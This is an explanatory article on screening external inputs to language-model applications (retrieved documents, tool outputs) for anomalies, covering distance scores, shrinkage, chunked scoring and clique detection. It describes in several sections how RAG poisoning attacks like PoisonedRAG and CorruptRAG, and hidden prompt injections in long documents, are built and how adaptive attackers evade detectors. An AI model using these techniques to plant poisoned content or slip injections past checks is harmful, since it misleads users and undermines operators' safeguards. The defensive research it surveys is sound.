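# Detecting anomalies in external inputs before a language model reads them: checks for embeddings, text and structured data

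## What is checked, and what counts as an anomaly

A language model continues the text in its context, which an application assembles for each request. The operator, who runs the application, writes one part of the context and the user writes another. Most useful applications also add material that neither of them wrote, such as web pages, emails, documents from a shared collection and results from other programs. External input, or untrusted context, is anything in the context that someone other than the operator or user could have written. A person who can edit one of those web pages can therefore add text to the model's context without access to the model or contact with its users.

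One defence is to examine external input before the model processes it and hold back whatever looks abnormal. This is a form of anomaly detection, which banks use to catch card fraud and network operators use to catch intruders. In their survey *Anomaly Detection*, Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) define anomalies as patterns that do not conform to a well-defined notion of normal behaviour. They warn that drawing a boundary around normal cases and flagging everything outside it gets harder when the anomalies come from malicious people, who adapt until their work looks normal. An attacker who knows how a check works and shapes the input to pass it is called an adaptive attacker, and such attackers cause much of the difficulty with external inputs.

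### One request, from question to answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant what the hotel limit is for a trip to Lisbon and what that comes to in dollars. The assistant needs the travel policy and today's exchange rate.

For the policy it uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means answering a question with documents fetched from a collection and added to the model's context. The fetching relies on embeddings. An embedding is a vector, often several hundred numbers long, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The same thing works for single words: Manolache (2021), in *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text*, reproduces a table from an early model in which the nearest neighbours of "France" include Spain and Italy. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the retrieval step as

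S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where Q is the question, T is a text in the collection, and f_Q and f_T are the models that compute their embeddings (sometimes one model does both jobs). Sim is usually the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, or cosine similarity, which does the same after scaling both vectors to length one. The k texts with the highest scores go into the context. With k = 5, the Lisbon question brings in five documents. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a text is true or who wrote it, so a text reaches the top five simply by resembling the question.

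To get the exchange rate, the assistant calls a tool, an outside program that returns a short record. This tool output might contain a currency pair, a rate, a time and a note. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values such a record may have. If the schema allows any string in the note, the note is a free-text field, and an outsider could write anything there.

The company can check a document when it enters storage, where it can stay for a long time, and again when a passage retrieved from it joins the prompt. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) places a trust boundary at each of these points in a RAG system.

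At the storage boundary, nobody is waiting for an answer, so the company can spend an hour comparing a new travel document with the entire collection, although it does not yet know which question the document will help answer. Once the retriever has picked its five documents, the company knows the question and can compare the five with one another, but every check now delays the reply. The exchange-rate record does not exist until the tool returns it, so the company can inspect it only between the tool's reply and the assembly of the context. Once inference begins (the model starts computing its answer), the material can already affect the answer.

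Research is spread unevenly across these moments. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works by where they intervene. Of the 64 mainly about attacks, 42 begin by planting content before retrieval. Of the 56 mainly about defences, only 4 act at that stage, while 12 act at retrieval, 21 act after it, and the other 19 concern confidentiality.

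### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

The defender uses a reference set, the inputs they believe to be clean, to estimate what normal inputs look like. Each new input then gets an anomaly score, a number for how much it departs from normal. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the input, quarantines it or sends it for review. Some techniques return only a label, normal or anomalous, but a score leaves more room for judgement. As Manolache points out, a bank does not want to treat every odd transaction as fraud, and a graded score lets it pass the doubtful ones to a person.

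The reference set can also be contaminated. Poisoned documents are documents that an attacker has written or altered so that the system retrieves them and they mislead the model. If they are already in the collection when the defender estimates what is normal, the estimate includes them. Chandola and colleagues note that techniques which learn from unlabelled data assume that normal cases far outnumber anomalies, and produce many false alarms when that assumption is wrong.

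A check's false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it lets through. Raising the threshold for flagging an input lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate, and the right threshold depends partly on how rare attacks are.

Papers often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC) to summarise how well an anomaly score separates attacks from clean inputs across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

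The AUC doesn't show how many poisoned documents a check catches at a given false-positive rate. For example, if four clean documents score 1, 2, 3 and 9 and two poisoned ones score 4 and 5, the poisoned document scores higher in six of the eight pairs of one poisoned and one clean document, so the AUC is 6/8 = 0.75. A threshold of 3.5 catches both poisoned documents but also flags one of the four clean ones. If the defender can't accept any false positives, the threshold has to rise to 9, and the check catches neither poisoned document.

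This happens with real data too. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) tested a perplexity threshold on poisoned passages for Natural Questions (NQ), a standard question-answering dataset. The threshold missed all of them, while perplexity's AUC was 0.773 or 0.729, depending on whether the passages opened with the question.

An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank attacks as more normal than clean inputs. *ADMIT* (2025), a paper on poisoning automated fact-checkers, reports an AUC of 0.23 for perplexity on its passages.

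### Four kinds of bad input

Much of the later evidence reuses documents from one attack, PoisonedRAG. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then creates poisoned documents with two parts. One part gets the document retrieved. If the attacker has no access to the retriever, this part is just the question itself, because the retriever looks for text similar to the question. The other part, written by GPT-4, asserts the false answer in about 30 words of ordinary prose. The attacker tests this passage by giving it to a model as the only context, and asks GPT-4 for a new one if the model does not produce the false answer. For NQ, this took fewer than two attempts on average.

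Zou and colleagues planted five poisoned documents for each of 100 questions in NQ's collection of 2,681,468 clean texts. The retriever fetched five documents per question, and on average 96% of them were poisoned (the poison fraction). Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer in 97% of attempts (the attack success rate). The models tested date from about 2023, so these rates may not carry over to current ones, but the method is still used in tests.

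The same experiments included several weaker attacks, which help to separate four things that a defender may want to catch.

Malformed data is a record that breaks its format, such as a rate written as a sentence, a missing time, or a currency code that does not exist. The cause is often a bug rather than an attacker, but malformed data can still mislead a model. It is the easiest of the four to define, because the schema defines the correct format.

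Optimised gibberish is text that an algorithm has adjusted, token by token, until its embedding lies close to the attacker's target questions. When Zou and colleagues planted such strings, the retriever returned 99% of them for the NQ questions, but the attack succeeded only 1% of the time because a meaningless string gives the model no false answer to repeat. Such text also tends to have high perplexity. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) sets a perplexity threshold of 200 because earlier work had found perplexities of at least 1,000 for texts optimised with HotFlip, a common method of this type.

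Hidden instructions are commands placed in external input, which the model may follow as if its user had given them. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. The text may be grammatical, and the sign of an attack, if there is one, is that it contains instructions to the model where one would expect information. In the NQ experiment, documents with instructions on what to answer succeeded 62% of the time.

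Fluent falsehoods state something untrue in the way a true document would, with no commands or strange wording. PoisonedRAG is an example, at least in the version without access to the retriever. When Zou and colleagues tried the false passage alone, without the part that gets it retrieved, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. A check that looks only for instructions will miss such a passage, and a perplexity check does little better.

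### Unusual and harmful are different properties

An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is, but the defender cares whether it is harmful. Anomaly and harm often occur together, which makes these checks worth running, but either can occur without the other.

An input can be unusual without being harmful. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), 495 clean NQ passages had an average perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while 275 poisoned passages averaged about 12.2 with a standard deviation of 2.1. Given these spreads, the passages with the highest perplexity must be clean. Real collections contain harmless but unusual text, such as tables, lists of names and badly scanned pages.

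An input can be harmful without being unusual. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a poisoned passage contains the false claim that a well-known executive has moved to run a different technology company. Executives do change jobs, and the passage reads like any other business news, so measuring it against other business news won't reveal that the claim is false, although checking the claim against what other sources report might.

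Security guidance recommends the control with this limitation. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used advice on software security, covers "anomalous input handling" in *2. Input threats*, part of its AI Exchange. The entry describes tools that detect odd input, meaning input that is significantly different from the training data or plainly invalid, without relying on any knowledge of what malicious input looks like. For documents in a RAG system, the company's own collection is probably a better reference than the training data, which the company may never have seen. OWASP advises running the detector on normal use and setting the threshold where the false positive rate is still acceptable.

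OWASP lists several responses to a flagged input: stopping the inference, cleaning the input and continuing, switching to a more cautious mode, and alerting a person. The choice depends on how certain the detection is and how much damage is possible. OWASP also cautions, "Not all anomalous input is malicious, and not all malicious input is anomalous." Input anomaly detection is recommended practice but not yet a formal requirement, since by OWASP's account no ISO/IEC standard covers it.

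### Anomalous alone, in context, or as a group

Chandola and colleagues distinguish point, contextual and collective anomalies, and a check built for one kind can miss another.

A point anomaly is a single item that stands out against the rest of the data, such as a card payment far larger than any the customer has made before. Among external inputs, an example is a string of optimised gibberish in a collection of travel policies, which can be detected by examining only the document that contains it.

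A contextual anomaly is abnormal only in certain circumstances. The survey's example is a shopper who spends $100 in an ordinary week and $1,000 at Christmas. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be suspicious. In the Lisbon request, a rate of 150 would be normal for yen per dollar but absurd for dollars per euro. Similarly, a sentence asking the reader to forward a file is normal in a colleague's email but very strange in the output of an exchange-rate tool. To catch either anomaly, the defender has to decide beforehand which facts make up the context (the currency pair, the source) and judge the input against them.

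A collective anomaly is a set of related items that are abnormal together, although each might pass alone. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow followed by a remote login and a file transfer, each of which can be harmless when it occurs elsewhere. The five documents that PoisonedRAG plants for one question are also a collective anomaly. Any one of them could be a normal document, but it is suspicious that all five make the same claim in almost the same terms. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated such documents for 100 NQ questions in *CleanBase*. The embeddings of documents for the same question formed tight clusters, while those of clean documents were scattered.

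An attacker who plants only one document, however, creates no collective anomaly, because there is no cluster to find. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes such an attack, CorruptRAG, which uses only one poisoned text per question. Inspecting groups of documents can therefore help detect PoisonedRAG but not CorruptRAG.

The form of the data further limits the choice of check. Distance is meaningful between two vectors but much less so between two currency codes. A schema can check that a rate is a number, but it is of little use for prose, where any string is valid. Checks on text usually use a consistency score, which measures how well the parts of a text, or several texts, fit together.

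| Type of data | Check | What it can flag |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Outlier statistics | Documents far from the reference set, or groups that lie too close together |
| Text | Consistency scores | Wording that reads unnaturally, or claims that other sources contradict |
| Structured tool output | Schema validation | Missing fields, wrong types and values outside the permitted range |

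## Measuring how far an embedding lies from normal ones

An embedding turns a document into a point in space, so a defender can treat a document as unusual when its point lies far from those of clean documents. The defender embeds a reference set, estimates its centre and spread, scores each new document by its distance from the centre, and compares the score with a threshold. A RAG system already computes embeddings for retrieval and the remaining arithmetic is quick, so the check adds little computation, whether it runs when documents are stored or after they are retrieved.

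### Centre, spread and score

Suppose the reference set contains n documents with embeddings a₁, …, aₙ, each a vector of d numbers. Their centre is the mean,

μ = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n.

The simplest anomaly score for a new embedding x is the Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance from the centre:

D(x) = √((x₁ − μ₁)² + … + (x_d − μ_d)²).

Distance from the centre treats all directions alike, although clean documents vary much more in some directions than in others. A company's travel policies might cover forty countries in the same dry official tone. A policy for a forty-first country would be normal, while one that reads like an advertisement would be unusual, even if both were equally far from the centre.

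Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by comparing each deviation with the normal variation in its direction. The defender computes the covariance matrix

S = [(a₁ − μ)(a₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (aₙ − μ)(aₙ − μ)ᵀ]/(n − 1),

a d × d table with the variance of each entry on its diagonal. The other cells record which entries tend to rise and fall together. The score is

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, but squaring does not change which documents rank as most unusual. If the cells off the diagonal are all zero, the formula divides each squared deviation by the variance of its entry and adds up the results.

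If embeddings had only two entries, with mean (0, 0) and covariance matrix S = diag(4, 0.25), clean documents would vary much more horizontally than vertically. The point (3, 0) would score 3²/4 = 2.25, while (0, 2) would score 2²/0.25 = 16, although it is nearer to the centre. If clean documents follow a normal distribution, 95% of them score below 5.99 in two dimensions, so a threshold there would pass (3, 0) and flag (0, 2). A threshold on Euclidean distance could not flag (0, 2) without also flagging (3, 0).

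### Why the covariance needs shrinking

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and S is hard to estimate in that many dimensions. The deviations of n documents from their own mean span at most n − 1 dimensions. With 300 clean documents and 768 entries, S therefore has zero variance in at least 469 directions. Computing the score would require dividing by zero in those directions, and S⁻¹ does not exist.

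Two reference documents at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) have the mean (0, 0) and S = diag(8, 0). Any new document even slightly above or below the horizontal axis would get an infinite anomaly score, because two documents are too few to show how much normal documents vary vertically. Having somewhat more documents than dimensions makes S invertible, but the smallest estimated variances still tend to be far too small, and the score divides by them.

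The usual repair is shrinkage, which blends S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

S_β = (1 − β)S + β·(tr(S)/d)·I.

Here tr(S) is the sum of the diagonal of S, so tr(S)/d is the average variance. I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), and β is a number between 0 and 1. Blending moves the variances toward their average and leaves their total unchanged. For the two documents above, β = 0.1 turns diag(8, 0) into diag(7.6, 0.4), which has an inverse.

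The price is that the score forgets part of what it learned about directions. In the earlier example, tr(S)/d is 4.25/2 = 2.125, and the scores change as follows:

| β | Score of (3, 0) | Score of (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 2.36 | 9.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.94 | 3.37 |
| 1 | 4.24 | 1.88 |

At β = 1 the score depends only on the straight-line distance, so (3, 0) again ranks as more anomalous than (0, 2). Even β = 0.5 is too high here, because any threshold that passes 95% of normally distributed clean documents would be above 5, and (0, 2) would pass.

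### Poisoned medical documents

The best results for this score come from *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The paper studies an attack that starts each planted document with a likely question, as the basic version of PoisonedRAG does, but then adds whatever text the attacker wants to spread.

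The experiments covered 225 combinations of three medical collections (about 126,000 to 2 million documents each), three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text, including invented diagnoses and personal contact details. An attempt succeeded if the poisoned document was one of the top two results for its question, and success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. When GPT-4 reworded the questions so that they no longer exactly matched the planted ones, the rate was still 80% or more in most of the cases tested.

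It's a little surprising that adding unrelated text to a question does so little harm to its ranking. Xian and colleagues explain this with a property they call orthogonal augmentation. Let f(q) be the embedding of a question q, and let p be a text whose embedding is nearly perpendicular to it. Appending p to q then moves the embedding by some vector v,

f(q + p) ≈ f(q) + v,

where v is itself nearly perpendicular to f(q). The retriever scores the combined text by its dot product with the question:

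f(q)·f(q + p) ≈ f(q)·f(q) + f(q)·v ≈ f(q)·f(q).

The last step holds because perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero. The poisoned document therefore scores about as well as a copy of the question would. For two of the retrievers, Contriever and MedCPT, the measured angle between the shift and the question was between 92 and 99 degrees on average. (Perpendicular embeddings don't require unrelated subjects. Random batches of medical exam questions were already about 70 degrees apart.)

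A poisoned document can easily outrank clean ones because its embedding stays close to the question's, while those of clean documents lie at a wide angle to it. On one question set with Contriever, the clean documents that the retriever found had an average dot product of 0.98 with their questions, compared with an average of 3.49 for a question's dot product with itself.

The same geometry makes the attack detectable, because a poisoned document differs from clean ones in a direction where clean ones vary little. Xian and colleagues compute μ and S_β from an anchor set, which contains clean documents associated with the questions they want to protect. They choose β by cross-validation, trying several values on data held back from the fit, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the anchor documents' scores. Detection rates were above 98% in almost all cases. The filter removed more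 than 95% of documents from PoisonedRAG.

A simpler score, the length of the embedding vector, caught fewer than half of the poisoned documents with two of the retrievers. With Contriever, it did about as well as the Mahalanobis score, probably because Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors and the poisoned documents differed in length from the clean ones. The amount of shrinkage mattered little within the range tested, with the detection rate falling from 99% to between 95% and 98% as β rose from 0.001 to 0.2.

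### What the 95th percentile leaves out

These detection rates are impressive, but the threshold was set using the same anchor documents used to estimate μ and S_β. About 5% of those documents score above it by construction, but the rate for new clean documents may differ.

The anchor documents tend to score lower than new clean documents because the centre and spread were fitted to them, and in high dimensions the gap can be very large. For example, suppose the anchors are 1,000 clean embeddings with 768 entries each, drawn from a normal distribution, and no shrinkage is used. The anchors score about 767 on average, while a new clean document from the same distribution scores about 3,340 on average. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the anchor scores would therefore flag practically every new document. Shrinkage narrows the gap, but the defender can only measure by how much with clean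 documents that were left out of the fit.

Keeping some documents aside to set the threshold takes little effort. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), which evaluates several other statistics for retrieved documents, sets each threshold on 500 held-out clean queries and then measures false positives on 200 more.

The anchor set is a demanding requirement because clean documents for the protected questions must already exist, and someone must have good reason to believe they are clean. This works for medical textbooks and might work for a company that has kept years of approved travel policies, but not for a question about yesterday's news or a collection that anyone could edit before the defender began checking it.

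The geometric argument behind the method also assumes that the attacker puts the question at the start of the document. An adaptive attacker could instead write an ordinary travel policy with a false hotel limit, and a distance score would probably miss it.

### A test with ten clean examples

In *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, Levi (2026) tries to use far fewer clean examples. Levi scores a language model's summary of all the retrieved documents together, rather than scoring each document separately.

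The study uses 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions with related Wikipedia passages. For each question, Levi assembles up to ten combinations of five clean documents and has a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, summarise each combination. A second model turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. Levi takes the mean of these embeddings as the centre and measures each clean summary's Euclidean distance from it. Levi then replaces one of the five documents with a poisoned one from PoisonedRAG, then two, and so on until more than half are poisoned, and measures the new summaries' distances from the same centre.

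To decide whether a new distance is abnormal, Levi uses Grubbs's test, a standard test for a single outlier. If the N clean distances have mean m and standard deviation s, the test statistic for a distance D is

G = |D − m|/s.

The test calls D an outlier if G exceeds

((N − 1)/√N) · √(t²/(N − 2 + t²)).

Here α is the significance level, which Levi sets at 0.1, and t is the value that a Student's t variable with N − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/(2N). For N = 10, t is about 3.36 and the critical value is about 2.18. If the clean distances averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the test would flag any summary farther than about 0.41 from the centre or, because the test is two-sided, closer than about 0.19.

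Three measurements used together missed 486 of the 2,496 combinations with at least one poisoned document, or 19.5%. They were the embedding distance, the activations of the model's last layer (the internal numbers from which it computes the next word) and TokenSAR, which measures how uncertain the model was while writing. The embedding distance alone detected 1,972 combinations, or 79%. TokenSAR detected 2,010, including all of those 1,972, so the embedding distance added no detections to TokenSAR's in this experiment.

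The defender doesn't need to know which question the attacker is targeting. When Levi had the model answer that question instead of writing a summary, the same number of poisoned combinations went undetected.

Levi did not measure false positives and leaves them to future work with more clean samples. Without a false positive rate, the 79% is hard to interpret, since a test that flagged everything would catch 100%. False positives may be a problem because the centre is computed from ten summaries, which pull it towards themselves, just as the anchor documents did. If the summaries were independent of one another, a new clean summary would lie about 11% farther from the centre than those ten, and its distance could look abnormal for that reason alone.

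A language model also has to read the suspicious documents and write a trial summary before the check can produce a score. This adds a model call to every request and exposes the model to whatever the documents contain. The trial model should therefore have no access to tools, and nobody should act on its summary.

### Several topics and one centre

Both methods work with groups of related documents, which either serve a set of protected questions or concern a single one. If a company saves effort by computing one centre for its whole collection, the method can fail completely.

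Suppose half of the collection is travel policies scattered around (−5, 0) and the other half is IT manuals scattered around (5, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction within each group. The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are no documents. The distance between the groups raises the horizontal variance to 26, so the covariance is diag(26, 1). A typical travel policy at (−5, 0) scores 25/26, or about 0.96. A strange document at (0, 0), five standard deviations from either group, scores 0, the most normal score possible.

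One solution is to estimate a separate centre and spread for each topic and use the lowest of the resulting scores. The document at (0, 0) would then score 25 against both groups. This requires a list of the legitimate topics and enough clean documents for each. If a topic has few documents, the estimate of its spread is unreliable, which is the problem shrinkage addresses.

The k-nearest-neighbour score measures a new document's distance to the kth closest document in the reference set, instead of its distance to a centre. The document at (0, 0) has no close neighbours, so it gets a high score, while a new travel policy has many close ones and gets a low score. The number of topics doesn't matter, and the defender doesn't have to invert a covariance matrix.

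Nearest-neighbour distance still uses the same scale everywhere. If travel policies lie 0.1 apart and blog posts lie 2 apart, a document at a distance of 1 from the nearest travel policies gets a lower anomaly score than an ordinary blog post. Local outlier factor (LOF) adjusts for this by comparing the density around a document with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means that the two densities are similar. Ignoring a smoothing step in the full definition, the document near the travel policies gets a LOF of about 10, because its neighbours are ten times closer to each other than to it, and the blog post gets about 1.

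### How much depends on the embedding and the anomaly

Two benchmarks show how well these scores work across many kinds of text, and what distances between embeddings can and cannot detect. Their anomalies are things like spam and off-topic articles, so the results don't measure detection rates for attacks on language models.

*TEXT-ADBENCH* (Xiao and Fan, 2026) fitted ten detectors to normal texts and tested them with 33 embeddings on twelve datasets. With the best embedding for each dataset, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUC of 0.907, and none of the more elaborate neural-network detectors beat it.

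The choice of embedding mattered far more. On a collection of text messages with spam as the anomalies, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 0.354 (worse than guessing) with GloVe, an older method based on word vectors, and 0.946 with the best of the newer embeddings. Xiao and Fan found no embedding that was best on every dataset, and they used labelled anomalies to pick the best one for each. A defender who has never seen the attack has no such labels, so the average over all 33 embeddings, 0.746 for these messages, is a more realistic estimate.

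The results are also consistent with mixed topics making anomalies harder to detect. In one dataset, normal texts are posts from 19 newsgroups and anomalies are posts from a "for sale" group. No combination of detector and embedding reached an AUC above 0.746 there. In the five datasets where normal texts come from a single category of Wikipedia entries, the best nearest-neighbour AUC was between 0.975 and 0.999. The anomalies also differ between these datasets, so the number of topics may not explain the whole gap. LOF did not close the gap, with a best AUC of 0.708 on the newsgroups.

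Distance barely separates some anomalies from normal texts. When positive film reviews are normal and negative ones are anomalies, the two kinds share their subject and most of their vocabulary. On one set of reviews, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.568 across embeddings. In a smaller comparison on these reviews, Xiao and Fan gave a 7-billion-parameter chat model a sample of normal texts and asked it to rate new ones. It reached 0.731, against 0.547 for nearest neighbours with an embedding from the same model family. On one of the Wikipedia datasets, nearest neighbours did better, reaching 0.980 against 0.564 for the chat model.

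*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with eight embeddings and eight detectors. The best combination for email spam had an AUC of 0.964, partly because garbled spelling and strings of links made the spam easier to detect. For hate speech and offensive language, the AUC rarely exceeded 0.6. This may be because, in plots of the embeddings, spam forms compact clusters away from normal messages, while hateful posts are scattered among harmless ones.

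Their two fake-news datasets are closer to the problem of fluent falsehoods. On false claims about COVID, nearest neighbours reached 0.954, and Cao and colleagues think differences in style and phrasing may explain this. Distance scores can catch false claims that are written differently from true ones. The best result was 0.792 on LIAR2, where telling true from false takes more outside knowledge.

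In *TAD-Bench*, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 0.170 on spam text messages with OpenAI's largest embedding model, far worse than guessing. Unlike Xiao and Fan's benchmark, *TAD-Bench* leaves the anomalies in the reference set. Spam messages resemble one another, so a spam message's nearest neighbours are probably other spam messages, close enough to give it a low anomaly score. Poisoned documents already in a collection can escape detection in the same way, unless the defender also looks for tight groups.

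### A short instruction in a long document

The poisoned documents discussed so far were malicious, or at least misleading, throughout. A hidden instruction may instead take up only two lines of a twenty-page report, and then it barely changes the embedding of the whole report.

A document's embedding behaves much like a weighted average of its sentences' embeddings. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) tested this by rebuilding document embeddings from sentence embeddings. The best weighted sum accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average.

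Treat the relationship as exact for a moment. Let the clean text have an embedding c and the inserted text an embedding u, both of length one and perpendicular to each other, and let the insertion make up a share w of the document. The new embedding points in the direction of (1 − w)c + wu, and its cosine similarity to the clean document is

(1 − w)/√((1 − w)² + w²).

An instruction of 40 words in a document of 200 words has w = 0.2 and leaves the similarity at 0.970. In a document of 4,000 words, w is 0.01 and the similarity is 0.99995. If both embeddings have length one, the instruction moves the short document by 0.24 and the long one by 0.01. Clean documents on the same subject differ from one another by far more than 0.01, so no usable threshold would catch the longer document. (Changing one figure in a policy can move its embedding just as little, although the change may matter a great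 deal.)

Measurements agree with this rough model. Lee and colleagues inserted meaningless placeholder text that made up 20% of the resulting document. When they put it at the end, the average similarity to the original was between 0.963 and 0.999, depending on how the embedding model represents word position. When they put it at the beginning, the average was between 0.819 and 0.981. Embedding models give more weight to the start of a text, so text near the end moves the embedding even less than its share of the document would suggest.

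*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) reports that documents with a real injection added had a median similarity of 0.93 to their original versions, and nearly all were at 0.8 or above. The median between two arbitrary clean documents from the same data was 0.47. A threshold loose enough to accept the normal variation among clean documents will therefore usually accept the injected ones too.

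Sometimes the instruction does not affect the embedding at all. Embedding models accept a limited amount of text, such as 512 tokens (words or word pieces) for the older model BERT, and a common way to handle longer documents is to cut off the end. If the answering model then receives the full document, it reads text that the check did not cover.

Surrounding text can also cause errors in detectors trained to recognise injections. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found that placing an instruction inside harmless content lowered these detectors' scores or kept them from rising. Biswas attributes this to the detectors' reliance on harmful-sounding wording, a different cause from the averaging described here.

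### Scoring documents piece by piece

The natural remedy is to split a document into chunks and score each one. If a 4,000-word report is split into twenty 200-word chunks, a 40-word instruction that falls within one chunk again makes up 20% of the text being scored, and it moves that chunk's embedding 24 times as far as it moved the whole report's. Smaller chunks increase the instruction's share further.

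If a system flags a document whenever any chunk exceeds the threshold, longer documents are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose 1% of clean chunks exceed the threshold and errors are independent. A clean document with two chunks then has about a 2% chance of being flagged. With 400 chunks, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) measured almost exactly this. Its detector, DeFuse, moves a short overlapping window through the text and gives the document the highest score that any window receives. It scores each window with a trained model instead of a distance, but it takes the highest score in the same way. On emails of 20 to 2,000 words, the AUC never fell below 0.9978. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, however, the false positive rate reached 100% at 2,000 words. Injected emails still scored higher than clean ones, but the clean emails' scores had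 risen past the threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths helps, but catching every injection still meant flagging 29.6% of clean emails at 2,000 words, compared with 0.2% at 20 words.

*LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections in long contexts, found the same trade-off in existing detectors. Smaller segments led to fewer missed injections but substantially more false positives, and no detector balanced the two well at any segment size.

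Another option is to give up the threshold and keep only the pieces that fit best. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, split the retrieved text into spans of one or more sentences, each at least 50 characters long, and embed every span along with the user's question. They then look for the set of spans C that maximises

MI(q, C) − α·Var(C).

The term MI(q, C) equals −½·log(1 − r²), where r is the cosine similarity between the question and the centre of the chosen spans, so it rewards relevance. Var(C) is the average squared distance of the spans from that centre, so it penalises outliers much like the Euclidean score at the start of this section. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the algorithm gives each span a weight and improves the weights in 20 small steps. It then keeps the five highest-weighted spans for short contexts and the top 40 for long ones.

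With relevance alone (α = 0), injections in short contexts succeeded 12.0% of the time against a small Llama model. Adding the outlier penalty (α = 0.4) cut the rate to 0.5% and raised the share of correct answers from 79.5% to 84.3%. Phan and colleagues also built contexts averaging 4,032 words, each with an injection somewhere inside. In these longer contexts, the average attack success rate across three models was between 0.4% and 1.6%, compared with 73% to 87% without a defence.

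They compared this with RAGDefender, a filter that groups passages by similarity and ignores the question. With RAGDefender, injections against the largest model tested succeeded 52% of the time in short contexts and 81% in long ones, compared with 76% in long contexts without any defence. A long text contains many harmless spans that differ from the rest, and without the question the filter has little basis for telling them from the injection. On short tool outputs, injections succeeded less than 1% of the time because the injected field stands out in a compact record.

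An attacker who knows the method can make the injection stand out less. Phan and colleagues tested an attack that placed two spans, both written on the document's topic, at opposite ends of the document. It succeeded 4.8% of the time in short contexts and 23.2% in long ones, where the share of correct answers also dropped to 65%. The method can also miss injections in code, tables and JSON records, because it splits text at the ends of sentences, which are rare there. An injection can then share a span with the legitimate data around it, and averaging again hides it in the span's embedding.

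## Finding groups of documents that are too similar

Documents planted for the same question often lie unusually close to one another, which is the opposite of what a distance score detects. If an attacker plants five travel policies with the same false hotel limit for Lisbon, all five resemble the question and make the same claim, so their embeddings cluster near the question's embedding. This is a collective anomaly, and a check can find it only by comparing documents with one another.

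In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how closely poisoned documents group together under three attacks: the basic version of PoisonedRAG, its white-box version, which uses access to the retriever to optimise the wording, and POISONCRAFT. They tested each attack on 100 questions from each of three datasets, for a total of 900 cases. In 896 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to each other on average than to the clean documents retrieved with them. In 862, a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned documents into a single cluster. On NQ, documents from the basic attack were 0.38 apart on average, while clean documents were 0.68 apart.

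### Linking similar documents

CleanBase, the method of Jin and colleagues, scans a whole collection before anyone asks a question. It needs no set of trusted documents, because it estimates normal similarity from the collection itself. The scan has three steps:

1. Embed every document and link it to the ten documents with the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. Take a random half of the links and compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities. Delete every link whose similarity is not above τ = μ + 2.5σ.
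3. Flag every document that belongs to a clique, meaning a set of at least three documents in which every pair is still linked.

If the links have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, τ is 0.90. Five false Lisbon policies with similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 keep all their links, so CleanBase flags all five. Suppose three hotel guides have similarities of 0.93 (A and B), 0.91 (B and C) and 0.86 (A and C). CleanBase removes the link between A and C, which leaves a chain instead of a clique, so it flags none of the guides.

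Without the deletion step, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the clean documents in NQ, because a document's nearest neighbours are often near neighbours of each other too.

### What the error bounds assume

Jin and colleagues also derive upper bounds on both error rates, for a stricter version that links two documents only if each is among the other's k nearest. Let p be the probability that two documents not planted together have a similarity above τ. Let N be the number of other documents in the collection, and let λ be p times the number of poisoned documents. Leaving out smaller terms, the false positive rate is at most

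1 − (1 − p)^(k(k−1)/2) + e^λ(k − 1)λ + C(N, k)·p^k,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from N. The three parts cover links among a clean document's neighbours, links from it to poisoned documents, and the chance that at least k others exceed the threshold.

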